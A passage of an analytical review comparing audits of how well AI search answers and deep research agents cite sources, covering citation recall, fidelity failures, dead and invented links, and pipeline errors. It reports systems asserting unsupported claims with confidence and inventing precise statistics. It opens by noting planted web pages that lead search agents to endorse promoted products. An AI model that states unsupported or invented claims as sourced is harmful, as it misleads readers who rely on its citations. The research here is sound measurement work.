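Several of these cues are easy to fake. Anyone can repeat a claim, echo the wording of a question or put a new date on an old page. Khan and colleagues warn that models recognise an outlet partly by how its name is spelled, which could help imitators. One model preferred the Associated Press's fact-checking service 80% of the time under its full name but only 53% under its handle on X, @apfactcheck. A real web address is harder to fake, because an impostor can call itself a national health agency but can't easily publish on the agency's website. In Song and colleagues' experiment, the address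 accounted for most of the effect of revealing the source.

Fact checkers deal with fake cues by searching for what others say about a source. An agent could do the same, but searching more isn't enough. In the study of planted pages, DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 4.9 searches per question and endorsed the promoted product or service in 9.1% of cases, while GPT-5.4-mini averaged 1.4 searches and did so in 0.8%. More searches on the same subject could return more planted pages.

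## How often do the citations support the claims?

Readers can check an answer only if the cited pages contain what it says. Three 2026 audits of Google's AI Overviews found support for 89%, 67% and 47% of the claims they checked. The researchers used different questions, different model judges, and different rules for which claims to count and which pages could support them. The choice of rule alone can make the same answer look well or poorly supported.

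### Two measures and an invented answer

In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, an early audit of answer engines, Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023) used two basic measures:

citation recall = (statements that their own citations fully support) ÷ (all statements that need support)

citation precision = (citations that support their statement) ÷ (all citations)

When recall is low, readers can't check many of the claims through the links beside them, and when precision is low, many of the links they open don't support the claims.

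Suppose an answer about melatonin makes ten claims, and seven of them have one link each. The linked page supports five of these. The sixth claim, that melatonin can cause drowsiness the next day, links to a newspaper article but appears only on the health agency's page, which the answer cites elsewhere. No cited page supports the seventh. The other three claims have no link, but each appears somewhere in the cited pages. An auditor could report any of these results:

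| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claims with a link, counting only the attached page | 5 ÷ 7 | 71% |
| All claims, counting only the attached page | 5 ÷ 10 | 50% |
| All claims, counting any cited page | 9 ÷ 10 | 90% |
| Every claim must have support | 9 of 10 have it | Fail |

Each linked claim has exactly one link, so the 71% is also the citation precision. The 50% is the citation recall. The 90% is the share of claims a reader could confirm by reading every cited page.

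These rules are easy to mix up. Liu and colleagues' best-known result is an average recall of 51.5%. *Verified Misguidance* (Seo, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the share of cited statements that had full support, but the 2023 measure also counted statements with no citation as unsupported. In the melatonin example, leaving out the uncited statements raises the figure from 50% to 71%. The 51.5% result is now mainly of historical interest because the answer engines of 2023 ran on much older models.

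### Xu and colleagues: 89% of claims

The highest figure comes from *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. Xu and colleagues collected AI Overviews for trending searches in March and April 2026 and split 7,491 of them into 98,020 atomic claims. They used a model judge, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, to compare each claim with the text of every page its AI Overview cited. This is the most generous rule in the table above, and it gives the melatonin answer 90%.

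The judge found that the cited pages supported 89.0% of the claims, didn't mention 7.0%, contradicted 2.7% and disagreed with one another about 1.4%. For example, one AI Overview said the Artemis II spacecraft orbits the Moon, while the cited pages said it would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

Two people checked 100 of the judge's verdicts, 20 from each of five categories, and agreed with 98 of them. In the other two, the judge had overstated the support. This agreement is high, but 85% of all claims were in the "clear" category, where the check covered only 20 verdicts and found one error. If one in 20 of the "clear" claims had no support, the unsupported share of all claims would be about 15%, not 11%. The error may have been milder, such as rating a vaguely supported claim as clear. The step that split answers into claims also missed about 17% of the facts in a sample of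 100 AI Overviews, so the judge never checked them.

The unsupported share could instead be too high, because the researchers' software didn't read the social media pages that some AI Overviews cited. About 60% of the contradicted or unmentioned claims came from AI Overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all of these claims, which is very unlikely, the unsupported share would fall to 5.3%.

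Some other failures came from timing. In the climate category, the citations supported only 48% of claims, mostly because people were searching for weather forecasts. The forecasts had changed by the time the software read the cited pages, sometimes days later.

### Oumi: 67% of claims

The New York Times commissioned another audit from Oumi, an AI start-up that builds models for checking claims. According to *Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026), Oumi searched Google for the questions in SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of more than 4,000 short factual questions with known answers. GPT-5 checked whether each AI Overview gave the right answer, and an unreleased Oumi model called HallOumi++ checked whether the cited sources supported each claim.

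Oumi could assess 1,609 of the AI Overviews that Google's Gemini 3 generated in early 2026. Of these, 91% gave the right answer. Their sources supported 67% of the 4,876 claims they contained, and only 39% of the answers were both correct and fully supported.

Many links in AI Overviews jump to a particular passage, and Oumi compared the claims only with those passages, not with whole pages. If the health agency's page discusses drowsiness two paragraphs below the linked passage, Oumi would count the claim as unsupported, even though a reader who opened the page could find the support. The 67% therefore probably understates how much support the cited pages contain. Oumi also dropped every question for which it couldn't find all the linked passages. This avoided marking claims as unsupported because of unreadable pages, but it left well under half of the questions, and these may not be typical.

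People checked the judge on only 25 correct AI Overviews and found no false positives and about 3% false negatives.

The most widely reported finding was that answers became harder to verify after Google upgraded from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. In Webb's breakdown, the share of correct answers that lacked full support rose from about 42% in October 2025 to 60% in February 2026, based on only 158 questions that Oumi could assess in both rounds. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports the rise as 37% to 56% of correct answers, but those figures are shares of all answers, including wrong ones.

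A rise of that size is unlikely to be chance, even with only 158 questions. But it is measured by the strictest rule in the table above, under which one unsupported claim fails the whole answer. If Gemini 3 wrote longer answers with more claims, more answers would fail even if each claim was as well supported as before. Webb gives no claim-by-claim figure for Gemini 2, so readers can't tell whether Gemini 3's claims are less well supported.

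Google spokesperson Ned Adriance told the Times that the study had "serious holes", because SimpleQA contains some incorrect answers and doesn't reflect what people search for. The Decoder adds that OpenAI chose questions for SimpleQA that at least one AI model had got wrong, and that AI Overviews can change between identical searches made seconds apart.

Google prefers a smaller version of SimpleQA that its own researchers have fact-checked. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two versions are within about 3% of each other. That is a reasonable answer to Google's complaint about wrong answers in the data, which affect the accuracy figures but not the support figures. Webb's reply doesn't address Google's other complaint, that few people search for such obscure facts. That is a reason not to apply the 67% to ordinary searches, but it doesn't explain why so many of these AI Overviews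 had claims that the linked passages didn't support.

### The medical study: 47% of cited statements

*Does the Citation Matter?*, published in October 2026, has the lowest figure. Between 16 and 18 September, the researchers sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations. AI Overviews appeared for 96.4% of the questions. The researchers counted each paragraph or bullet point as one statement, for a total of 24,060.

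Only about half of these went into the support figure:

| Type of statement | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cited, and an attached page supports it | 5,735 | 23.8% |
| Cited, and no attached page supports it | 6,440 | 26.8% |
| Factual, with no citation | 4,996 | 20.8% |
| Unresolved because a cited page was unreadable | 2,618 | 10.9% |
| Headings and conversational text | 4,271 | 17.8% |

The 47.1% is the first row divided by the sum of the first two rows. It is the same kind of figure as the 71% in the melatonin example. If we also count uncited factual statements as unsupported, the 47.1% falls to 33%. The supported share of cited statements would be 56% if all the unresolved statements had support, and 39% if none did.

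In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child bumped their head. The AI Overview included advice to keep the child awake, but none of the attached pages included that advice.

The judge was HallOumi-8B, a public model from Oumi. Two people coded 100 statements by hand and agreed with it on 81. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, the person found support and the judge didn't. The judge recognised 76.1% of the statements that people considered supported (its sensitivity) and 90.9% of those that people considered unsupported (its specificity). The researchers used these error rates to correct the result:

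corrected support = (0.471 + 0.909 − 1) ÷ (0.761 + 0.909 − 1) ≈ 0.567

The corrected figure of 56.7% is a better estimate than 47.1%, but a sample of 100 leaves a wide margin of error, from 45.3% to 68.6%. The two people coded different statements, so nobody knows how often they would have agreed.

The researchers write that Oumi evaluated AI Overviews with "the same HallOumi classifier model". This appears to be a mistake, because Webb says Oumi used HallOumi++, a newer version it hadn't released. The two judges also read different text, since the medical researchers' judge read whole pages in overlapping sections. The gap between 67% and 47% therefore can't show how much worse AI Overviews do on medical questions than on trivia.

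### Why the three results differ so much

| | Xu and colleagues | Webb | *Does the Citation Matter?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Trending searches | Hard trivia | Health conversations |
| Date of the answers | March to April 2026 | Early 2026 | September 2026 |
| What counts | All claims found | All claims | Statements with a citation |
| What can support it | Any cited page | Linked passages | The attached pages |
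| Model judge | Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | HallOumi++ | HallOumi-8B |
| Human check | 100 verdicts | 25 answers | 100 statements |
| Unreadable pages | Skipped social media | Dropped the question | Left 2,618 statements unresolved |
| Supported | 89.0% | 67% | 47.1% (56.7% corrected) |

The topic can't explain the gap between the highest and lowest figures. Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of claims on health searches, their highest figure for any category, although few of their AI Overviews were about health. The medical researchers suggest that the gap arose because their questions were harder and their judge was different. Claims in answers to harder questions did have somewhat less support. But among single questions of 44 words or fewer, the medical researchers' figure rose only to 49.9%, so length and complexity explain little of the gap.

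The judge's errors have a larger effect, since correcting for them adds nearly 10 percentage points. The judge was strict partly because one section of one page had to support a whole sentence, so a sentence that combined facts from two pages could fail even if the two together supported all of it. But the rule was lenient in another way, because a paragraph passed if at least half of its factual sentences did.

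The rule about which pages count as support probably explains much of the rest. In Amani and colleagues' chatbot data, many claims were supported by a different citation from the one beside them. If AI Overviews are similar, a reader who opens only the attached link will find the claim unsupported far more often than the 11% figure suggests. The simplest way to find out would be to apply both rules to the same answers, but none of the three AI Overview audits did this.

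Two of the audits look much more alike under the strictest rule, by which an answer passes only if every claim is supported. In Xu and colleagues' audit, 41.9% of AI Overviews passed, while 39% of Oumi's were correct and fully supported. Xu and colleagues' answers had many more chances to fail, with about 13 claims each compared with about three in Oumi's. If each claim had an independent chance *p* of being supported, an answer with *n* claims would pass with probability *p*ⁿ. That is 0.89¹³ ≈ 22% for a 13-claim answer in Xu and colleagues' audit and 0.67³ ≈ 30% for a three-claim answer in Oumi's. The actual pass rates were higher in both audits, partly because answers vary in length and probably also because unsupported claims tend to occur together. In 2.7% of Xu and colleagues' AI Overviews, more than half of the claims lacked support.

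### What goes wrong when a citation fails

Seo and colleagues tested a wider range of systems and distinguished several kinds of failure. In March and April 2026, they sent ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Perplexity 11,200 questions from 28 Stack Exchange communities, where users answer one another's questions about subjects such as medicine, law and programming. They then scored 761,495 pairs, each a sentence and one page it cited.

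A citation is a fidelity failure when the cited page doesn't support the sentence, or when the sentence seriously misrepresents the page. It is a suitability failure when the site is the wrong type for the subject, such as when an answer to a medical question cites a personal blog. It is an alignment failure when the page's purpose conflicts with what the user wants, such as when an answer to a factual question cites an advertisement.

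| Type of failure | Share of citations | The melatonin answer would fail if it... |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 30.6% | linked a claim about drowsiness to a page that never mentions it |
| Suitability | 27.1% | relied on a stranger's blog |
| Alignment | 5.1% | cited a supplement advertisement for a question about risks |

The fidelity rate is a form of citation precision, so it is closer to the medical study's measure than to Xu and colleagues'. Seo and colleagues describe it as the share of citations that "distort their sources", but most of these failures aren't distortions. In 24.5% of all citations, the claim didn't appear on the cited page at all. They call this fabrication, which is also too strong a word, because the claim may be true and may appear on another page that the answer cites. Xu and colleagues likewise found that cited pages failed to mention a claim about 2.6 times as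 often as they contradicted one.

The three failures occurred almost independently. If they were fully independent, 0.306 × 0.271 × 0.051 ≈ 0.42% of citations would fail in all three ways, and 0.42% did. An audit that checked only whether the page supported the sentence would therefore miss most of the unsuitable sources.

Models that did well on fidelity often did badly on suitability. Claude Haiku had the lowest rate of fidelity failures (12.3%) but a fairly high rate of suitability failures (30.1%), because it often cited blogs. GPT-5 cited many official sites, and only 8.0% of its citations failed on suitability, but 42.3% failed on fidelity. Seo and colleagues call this a trade-off that no model avoids. The pattern may just reflect how these companies' products differed that spring, since ten models from five companies give only a few independent examples.

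Differences between companies accounted for 88% of the variation in fidelity, and the researchers attribute this mainly to each company's search system. Link placement may also contribute, because when a model puts one link at the end of a paragraph to cover all of it, this method compares the page only with the sentence that contains the link. Companies can also change fidelity without changing the search. A Perplexity model that reasons before answering failed on 18.0% of its citations, compared with 34.1% for the version that doesn't, and it made about half as many citations.

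The judge was GPT-4o mini, an older and fairly weak model. Three people checked 200 examples of each type of judgment, and the model's judgments agreed well with the majority's (kappa between 0.79 and 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement). The larger problem is that the researchers couldn't read the pages behind 36.8% of the citations. Forums and blogs blocked their software most often, so the researchers call all their failure rates lower bounds. That makes sense for suitability, because forums and blogs are the sites most likely to be unsuitable, but not for fidelity, because nobody knows whether the unread pages supported the sentences.

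Errors also add up over a long answer. Claude Sonnet failed on fidelity in 13.1% of its citations, but it made nearly 13 citations per response, and 62.9% of its responses had at least one such failure. Depending on the model, 71% to 96% of responses had at least one failure of any of the three types. The paper sometimes presents this as the share of users who encounter a misleading citation, but it is the share of responses that contain one, and many users won't open the link that fails.

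### Can AI systems cite the news correctly?

The best-known test by journalists is *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, which the *Columbia Journalism Review* published in March 2025. Researchers at Columbia University's Tow Center gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. People judged the answers and found that the tools got more than 60% of the 1,600 queries wrong, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

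The tools also rarely expressed doubt. ChatGPT misidentified 134 articles but signalled uncertainty in only 15 of its 200 responses. The paid versions of Perplexity and Grok gave more right answers than the free ones but also more wrong ones, because they answered more of the questions. Of Grok 3's 200 responses, 154 had citations that led to error pages.

This test measured whether the tools could find the source of a quotation, not whether cited pages supported the tools' claims. It also favoured ranked lists, because the researchers chose only excerpts for which Google returned the original article among its first three results. The test does show that in early 2025 these tools were much worse than an ordinary search at a simple task, but its 60% error rate is weak evidence of how often a news summary would have had bad citations. The findings on broken links are also dated, at least for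 ChatGPT, whose links rarely led to missing pages in Amani and colleagues' later data. However, Seo and colleagues found that more than 14% of the citations from Google's two models led to pages they couldn't reach, some of which had once existed.

EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) was a larger test that used questions people might really ask about the news. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC worked with 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, whose journalists judged more than 3,000 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. According to AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study*, a summary from a broadcasters' association, 45% of answers had at least one significant problem, 31% had serious sourcing problems and 20% had major accuracy problems, such as invented or outdated details.

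Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, largely because of its sourcing. If the four assistants answered equal numbers of questions, the other three averaged about 35%, so the overall rate of 45% is a poor estimate for any of them.

"Sourcing problems" is a broader category than citation support because it covers missing, misleading and incorrect attributions. An answer that correctly reported a BBC story without naming the BBC could count as a sourcing problem even if all its claims were supported. Journalists are well qualified to spot such errors, and their judgments avoid the weaknesses of a model judge. However, they work for organisations that compete with these assistants for audiences, and the EBU (2025) is pressing regulators to act on the problem. The study also had no ranked list for comparison.

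The results were somewhat better than in the BBC's first round, published in February 2025. The EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no later round seems to have appeared. Advanced Television's July report, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), still gives the October 2025 figures. These assistants have changed a great deal since then, so the 45% shouldn't be taken as a current error rate.

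### Why accurate answers can have poor citations

Whether a claim is true and whether its citation supports it are separate questions, so accuracy can rise while citation support falls. In Oumi's comparison of Gemini 2 and Gemini 3 on the 158 questions, the share of correct answers rose from 89% to 94%, while the share that were both correct and fully supported fell from 52% to 38%. This can happen partly because Oumi judged accuracy only on the fact the question asked for, but judged support on everything in the answer. A model that gets the main fact right and adds three details from memory would score well on accuracy and badly on support.

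An AI search answer can be wrong or unsupported even when the search finds the right page. The Decoder describes an AI Overview that found the Classical Music Hall of Fame's page listing Yo-Yo Ma as a member, yet its answer was that there was no record of his induction. Another AI Overview gave the wrong opening year for the Bob Marley Museum after citing a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page that disagreed with one another.

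In the medical study, GPT-4.1 graded the AI Overviews using criteria that physicians had written for each question. The AI Overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. For 2,065 questions, physicians had also listed specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claims to avoid, and 22.2% of the AI Overviews for those questions made at least one. For example, an AI Overview might recommend checking blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. On emergency questions, however, 94.9% referred the user to care with appropriate urgency.

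Neither accuracy nor completeness was related to how well the citations supported the statements. The correlation with the combined score was 0.01. AI Overviews with no citations scored about the same as those with citations (40.4% against 39.2%). The researchers suggest this may be because the cited pages are out of date, because Gemini answers mainly from model memory, or because it writes the answer first and then looks for pages that seem to fit.

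The way the study measured accuracy is another likely reason. About 89% of the accuracy points that AI Overviews lost were for omissions, and 11% were for incorrect statements. Omitted information has no citations to check, so a score based mostly on omissions would have little connection with citation support even if unsupported sentences were often false. Errors by the two model judges would also hide a weak relationship. Researchers had tested the grading method against physicians' judgments, but only on general criteria shared across many conversations, which made up 15% of the criteria in this study.

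Other evidence suggests that support is some indication of accuracy. In Oumi's data, the sources supported about 68% of the claims in correct AI Overviews but only about half of those in incorrect ones. Amani and colleagues' factuality scores for chatbots show a similar pattern. An unsupported claim is therefore somewhat more likely to be wrong, but neither result is strong enough for readers to treat the quality of a citation as proof that a claim is right or wrong.

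### Why better sources don't guarantee better support

Xu and colleagues found that the quality of the sources and the share of supported claims were "largely independent", so Google could cite more reputable sites and still leave just as many claims unsupported. A credibility score applies to a whole site, while support depends on whether a particular page contains a particular claim. The model can also misread an excellent page or link to it from the wrong sentence.

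Support varied somewhat by topic even after the researchers set aside searches for live information such as school closures. Citations supported 85.9% of claims in shopping and 89.4% in technology, compared with 91.8% in science and 93.7% in politics. The cited sites in shopping and technology also had lower average credibility scores. Xu and colleagues think this is because some topics have more authoritative writing for a model to draw on. But sports had only average support, even though its sources were among the best-rated of any category.

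Seo and colleagues' results suggest that a model can cite good sources and still make claims those sources don't support. GPT-5 drew 41.8% of its citations from official institutions, compared with an average of 17.5% for all ten models, but still had one of the higher rates of fidelity failures. In the medical study, signs of a careful page, such as a named author and a list of references, had a very weak negative correlation with the quality of the answer (−0.05). A second set of criteria, which gave credit to pages from medical institutions or with a qualified author, had a weak positive correlation (0.10).

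## Does longer research produce better citations?

Longer research does not reliably produce better citations. A deep research agent makes many searches and writes a long cited report, so it usually offers more links than a short answer. But information also passes through more steps, and a claim can lose its source or change its meaning at each one. In one test from May 2026, the cited pages supported a smaller share of two models' claims when the models could search more. The drop was steep for one model, but its cause is unclear, and the scoring may explain part of it.

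### How an agent writes a report

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) analyzed three leading open-source systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. Each divides the work among several components, and a language model runs most of them. Commercial products may work differently.

A planner might split the melatonin question into short-term safety, long-term safety and interactions with other drugs. A researcher component then searches for each part. The search step returns passages copied from web pages, or summaries of them, and the researcher turns these into notes with links. An orchestrator, which directs the other components, then assembles the notes into a report and edits it. AI-Q's orchestrator works from the notes and some copied passages, so it can write about a study without receiving the whole page.

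Hirsch and colleagues compare this to a game of telephone. A component can write something the material it received doesn't fully support, which they call a hallucination. It can also repeat an uncited claim from a note, drop a citation the note included, or keep only some of the citations a claim needs.

In one AI-Q report, a sentence about the investment company Berkshire Hathaway came from a note that cited the company's 1992 shareholder letter. The claim was right, but the orchestrator left out the link, so readers couldn't check it. In another case, a researcher component cited a PwC press release for the firm's $1 billion investment in AI, then added that this was about 0.5% of annual fee income, but didn't cite the other pages that figure came from.

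### Which step makes the mistakes?

To find out, the researchers ran the systems on 20 questions and sampled up to ten sentences per component for each question. A model judge compared each sentence with the material that the component had received:

| Share of samples with a mistake | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying passages from a page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Summarising one page | – | 0.9% | 14.9% |
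| Summarising several pages together | 62.0% | – | – |
| Writing research notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Drafting chapters | – | 61.6% | – |
| Assembling the report | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

The systems handled single pages fairly well but made far more mistakes when they combined pages. The error rates include missing citations and sentences that were only partly supported, so they don't show how often the systems wrote something false.

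Citations supported 58.7% of the claims that needed them in AI-Q's finished reports, 28.5% in MS-Agent's and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit's. MS-Agent did badly partly because its reports sometimes cited its own internal notes instead of web pages. The researchers traced the failures back through each system and attributed 84.7% of AI-Q's, 52.6% of MS-Agent's and all of TrajectoryKit's to the orchestrator.

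The 84.7% probably overstates how many failures the orchestrator caused. The tracing starts from the finished report and stops at the first mistake it finds. If a researcher component writes an unsupported claim about melatonin without a citation and the orchestrator repeats it, the method attributes the error to the orchestrator for using an uncited note. AI-Q's notes had mistakes in most of the sampled sentences, so earlier errors may have caused many of the failures attributed to the orchestrator.

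The systems also made different kinds of mistakes. About 70% of the AI-Q orchestrator's failures and 99% of the MS-Agent orchestrator's were missing or incomplete citations, while 95% of all TrajectoryKit failures were hallucinations. TrajectoryKit often attached an invented, precise statistic to a source that didn't contain it. It uses a small model at every step, whereas the other two use stronger models as orchestrators. Hirsch and colleagues think this explains the difference, though they didn't test it by swapping the models.

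An experiment on 50 questions tested two simple changes to AI-Q. One gave the orchestrator copied passages instead of the researcher agents' notes, and the other told it not to use uncited information. Citation recall rose from 64.5% to about 70% with either change, and report quality hardly changed. But each recall figure has a standard error of three to four points, so a gain of about five points could be due to chance. The automated judge also matched people's verdicts on only 76% of 50 sentences.

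### Do the links lead anywhere?

A citation can fail because the link is dead, because the page is about something else, or because the page doesn't support the claim. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) studied the first problem. It checked links from two deep research agents and eight models with ordinary web search, mostly from 2025. It counted a link as invented if the link was dead and the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web, had no copy of the page.

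Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links were dead, including 3% to 13% that the researchers counted as invented. The two deep research agents together had an invented share of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the other models. That comparison is misleading, because Google's agent supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links:

| Share of links counted as invented | Deep research | Ordinary search |
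|---|---|---|
| Google | 13.3% | 4.6% to 4.8% |
| OpenAI | 3.5% | 5.4% to 8.8% |

Google's deep research produced more invented links than its ordinary search, but OpenAI's produced fewer. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, but they couldn't check this.

They also describe their estimates of invented links as conservative. However, the estimate for Google's agent could be too high if many of the pages it cited, an average of 113 per report, were too obscure for the archive to have saved.

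Dead links are fairly easy to fix. The researchers gave three models a tool that checks links and let them correct their answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visits, but most of those in a sample were live or merely blocked. In an early trial, the much smaller GPT-5 nano used the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged.

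### Do the pages support the claims?

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, checked for all three problems. The researchers, who work at PwC, had 14 models search the web and write cited reports. Software then matched each sentence with its links and fetched the pages, and a model judge decided whether each page was on topic and whether it supported the sentence. These are seven of the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google:

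| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

All 11 models cited working links at least 94% of the time and relevant pages more than 80% of the time, but the share of citations that supported their claims ranged from 39% to 77%. So a reader who checks a claim about melatonin and finds that the link opens a page about melatonin still knows little about whether the page supports the claim. The other three models, which are open-weight, produced a cited report for only 17% to 40% of the questions.

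The paper lists 130 questions, but each model probably answered fewer. Every success rate is a multiple of one thirtieth, which fits about 30 questions per model, and one of the rates, 83.3%, is impossible with 130 questions.

Onweller and colleagues also argue that there is a trade-off between the number of citations and their accuracy, because OpenAI's models gave the most citations and scored lower than Anthropic's. But the comparison covers only three companies, and their models differ in many other ways that could explain this.

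### Does more searching reduce support?

The researchers then limited how many times two of the models could use their tools, such as web search, before writing the report:

| Maximum tool calls | Supported, GPT-5.4 | Supported, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

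At every search limit, more than 92% of links worked and more than 92% of pages were on topic. Onweller and colleagues conclude that models find suitable pages no matter how much they search, but become overloaded when they have to combine those pages.

The evidence for Claude's decline is thin. The paper gives no sample sizes or margins of error for this experiment. With a limit of 50 calls, 98.0% of Claude's links worked and 61.2% of its claims had support. The smallest sample that could produce both figures is 49 citations, of which 48 worked and 30 supported their claims. With that sample, the margin of error would be about 14 points in either direction, and Claude's decline was 22 points. GPT-5.4's decline of 62 points is much harder to attribute to chance, though most of it came in two drops, between 2 and 10 calls and between 100 and 150.

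The results also differ from those of the main test, where GPT-5.4 scored higher than it did here with any limit of 10 or more, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower than it did here with any limit. Scores evidently depend a lot on the questions or the setup.

The scoring itself could produce a fall like this. The judge that decided whether a page was on topic saw only its first 5,000 characters, or about 800 words. The paper doesn't say whether the same limit applied to the judge that checked support, which failed a claim if it couldn't find it in the text. For example, a report might cite a long review for a finding about melatonin and heart failure that appears on the ninth page. A judge that saw only the opening would accept the review as relevant but mark the claim as unsupported. If deeper searches lead to longer documents, or to details further down the page, relevance scores would stay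 high while support scores fell, even if every citation was correct. Real mistakes by the model would produce the same pattern, so the scores alone can't distinguish between the two causes.

Longer research may also lead to claims that are harder to support. An agent limited to two tool calls can do little more than repeat a simple fact, such as that melatonin can cause drowsiness, while one that makes 150 calls might write that three large studies disagree about long-term risks, and cite all three. The researchers judged each link separately, so each study would have to support the whole sentence by itself. They also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so a report that ended a paragraph of its own analysis with one link could fail several times.

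These problems could account for all of Claude's fall and some of GPT-5.4's. A better experiment would have agents establish the same facts with different amounts of searching, and have people check a sample against the full pages. *CompareDR* (2026), a later benchmark, avoids some of the problems with the judge. It allows verdicts of partial support and insufficient material, and it doesn't count a page that failed to load as evidence against the claim.

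### Why other benchmarks give different figures

The deep research agents of 2025 appeared to do much better. *DeepResearch Bench* (Du, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested them on 100 research tasks written by experts. The cited pages supported 78.0% of the cited statements from OpenAI's agent, 81.4% from Google's, 83.6% from Grok's and 90.2% from Perplexity's. Two older Claude models with ordinary search reached about 94%. Google's agent had by far the most supported citations per report (111, compared with 8 for Grok's), so readers could check much more of what it wrote, and its error rate was similar.

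We can't conclude that citations became worse between 2025 and 2026, because the two studies used different methods and tested different systems. Du and colleagues used a model to pair each statement with its links, while Onweller and colleagues used software that also applied citations to earlier sentences. Du and colleagues judged whether the cited page gave sufficient evidence, and counted repeated statements of one fact from the same page only once. They mostly tested finished commercial products, while Onweller and colleagues put different models into their own agent. Rao and colleagues add that Du and colleagues' benchmark, DeepResearch Bench, assumes the cited pages can be retrieved, so it may overstate how many citations a reader could confirm.

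The citation quality scores in *DRACO* (2026), a benchmark from Perplexity, measure whether a report cites the right primary documents, not what share of its claims are supported. They range from 42% to 65%. Experts wrote the criteria for each of 100 tasks, including about five per task on citations. A melatonin report that accurately cited ten newspaper articles could score badly. Scores also depend heavily on the judge. Perplexity's best agent scored 75.5% overall with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge and 50.4% with GPT-5.2, although the ranking of the systems was fairly stable.

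In *DRACO*, longer reports didn't have better citations. OpenAI's o3 agent produced the most text, about 25,000 tokens (the pieces of words that models process), and scored 45.8% for citation quality. Perplexity's best agent produced about 8,800 tokens and scored 64.6%. It also took in about 17 times as much text as OpenAI's agent, so more reading doesn't always come with worse citations. These are different products, and Perplexity designed the test, so the comparison is only suggestive.

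An agent can also score badly because it hardly cites anything. In *DREAM* (2026), two open-source agents scored 4.78 and 1.03 for citations, mainly because they rarely linked claims to particular sources. One of them ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which produced cited reports for most questions in Onweller and colleagues' test, so the software and instructions around a model can matter as much as the model.

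### Are newer models better?

The newest models are probably better at citing sources, but no one seems to have published a test of how often the pages cited in their deep research reports support the claims. Steel.dev, which tracks *DRACO* results, lists an overall score of 86.4% for Claude Mythos 5, well above any system in the original paper. However, Anthropic ran that test itself with a different judge from the paper's, and the list doesn't separate citation quality from the rest of the score. Such scores also mean little unless the judge is named, since Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% with one judge and 58.8% with another.

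*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of a topic the reports covered. Claude Opus 5 with ordinary web search did best, at 57.0%, while three dedicated deep research systems scored between 35.2% and 49.5%. So a "deep research" label doesn't guarantee broader coverage, though the dedicated systems may have run on older models.

Newer models do much better than older ones when they have to quote their evidence. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), models supported clinical claims with word-for-word quotations. Claude Opus 5 attached a verified quotation to 97.9% of its claims, compared with 50.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 34.4% for GPT-4.1 mini. Quotations make the relevant passage easier to find, but a genuine quotation can still fail to support the claim beside it.

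Recent models can also exaggerate what a source covers. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) tested models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on whether earlier papers had already studied a research question. Some answers overstated how closely a paper addressed the question. But in one part of the test, when the models other than Astra checked their own claims as a separate task, they rejected 25 of 28 wrong ones. A separate check may help more with these errors than another round of searching.

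## Do people open and check the sources?

People mostly don't open the sources. In the best-known browsing study, people clicked a source cited in Google's AI summary on about 1% of visits to pages with a summary. A later randomised experiment showed that these summaries cause people to visit fewer outside websites. But click rates are a weak guide to how carefully people judge what they read, since someone may leave without clicking after finding a good answer, or click just to read more.

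### What people did after seeing an AI summary

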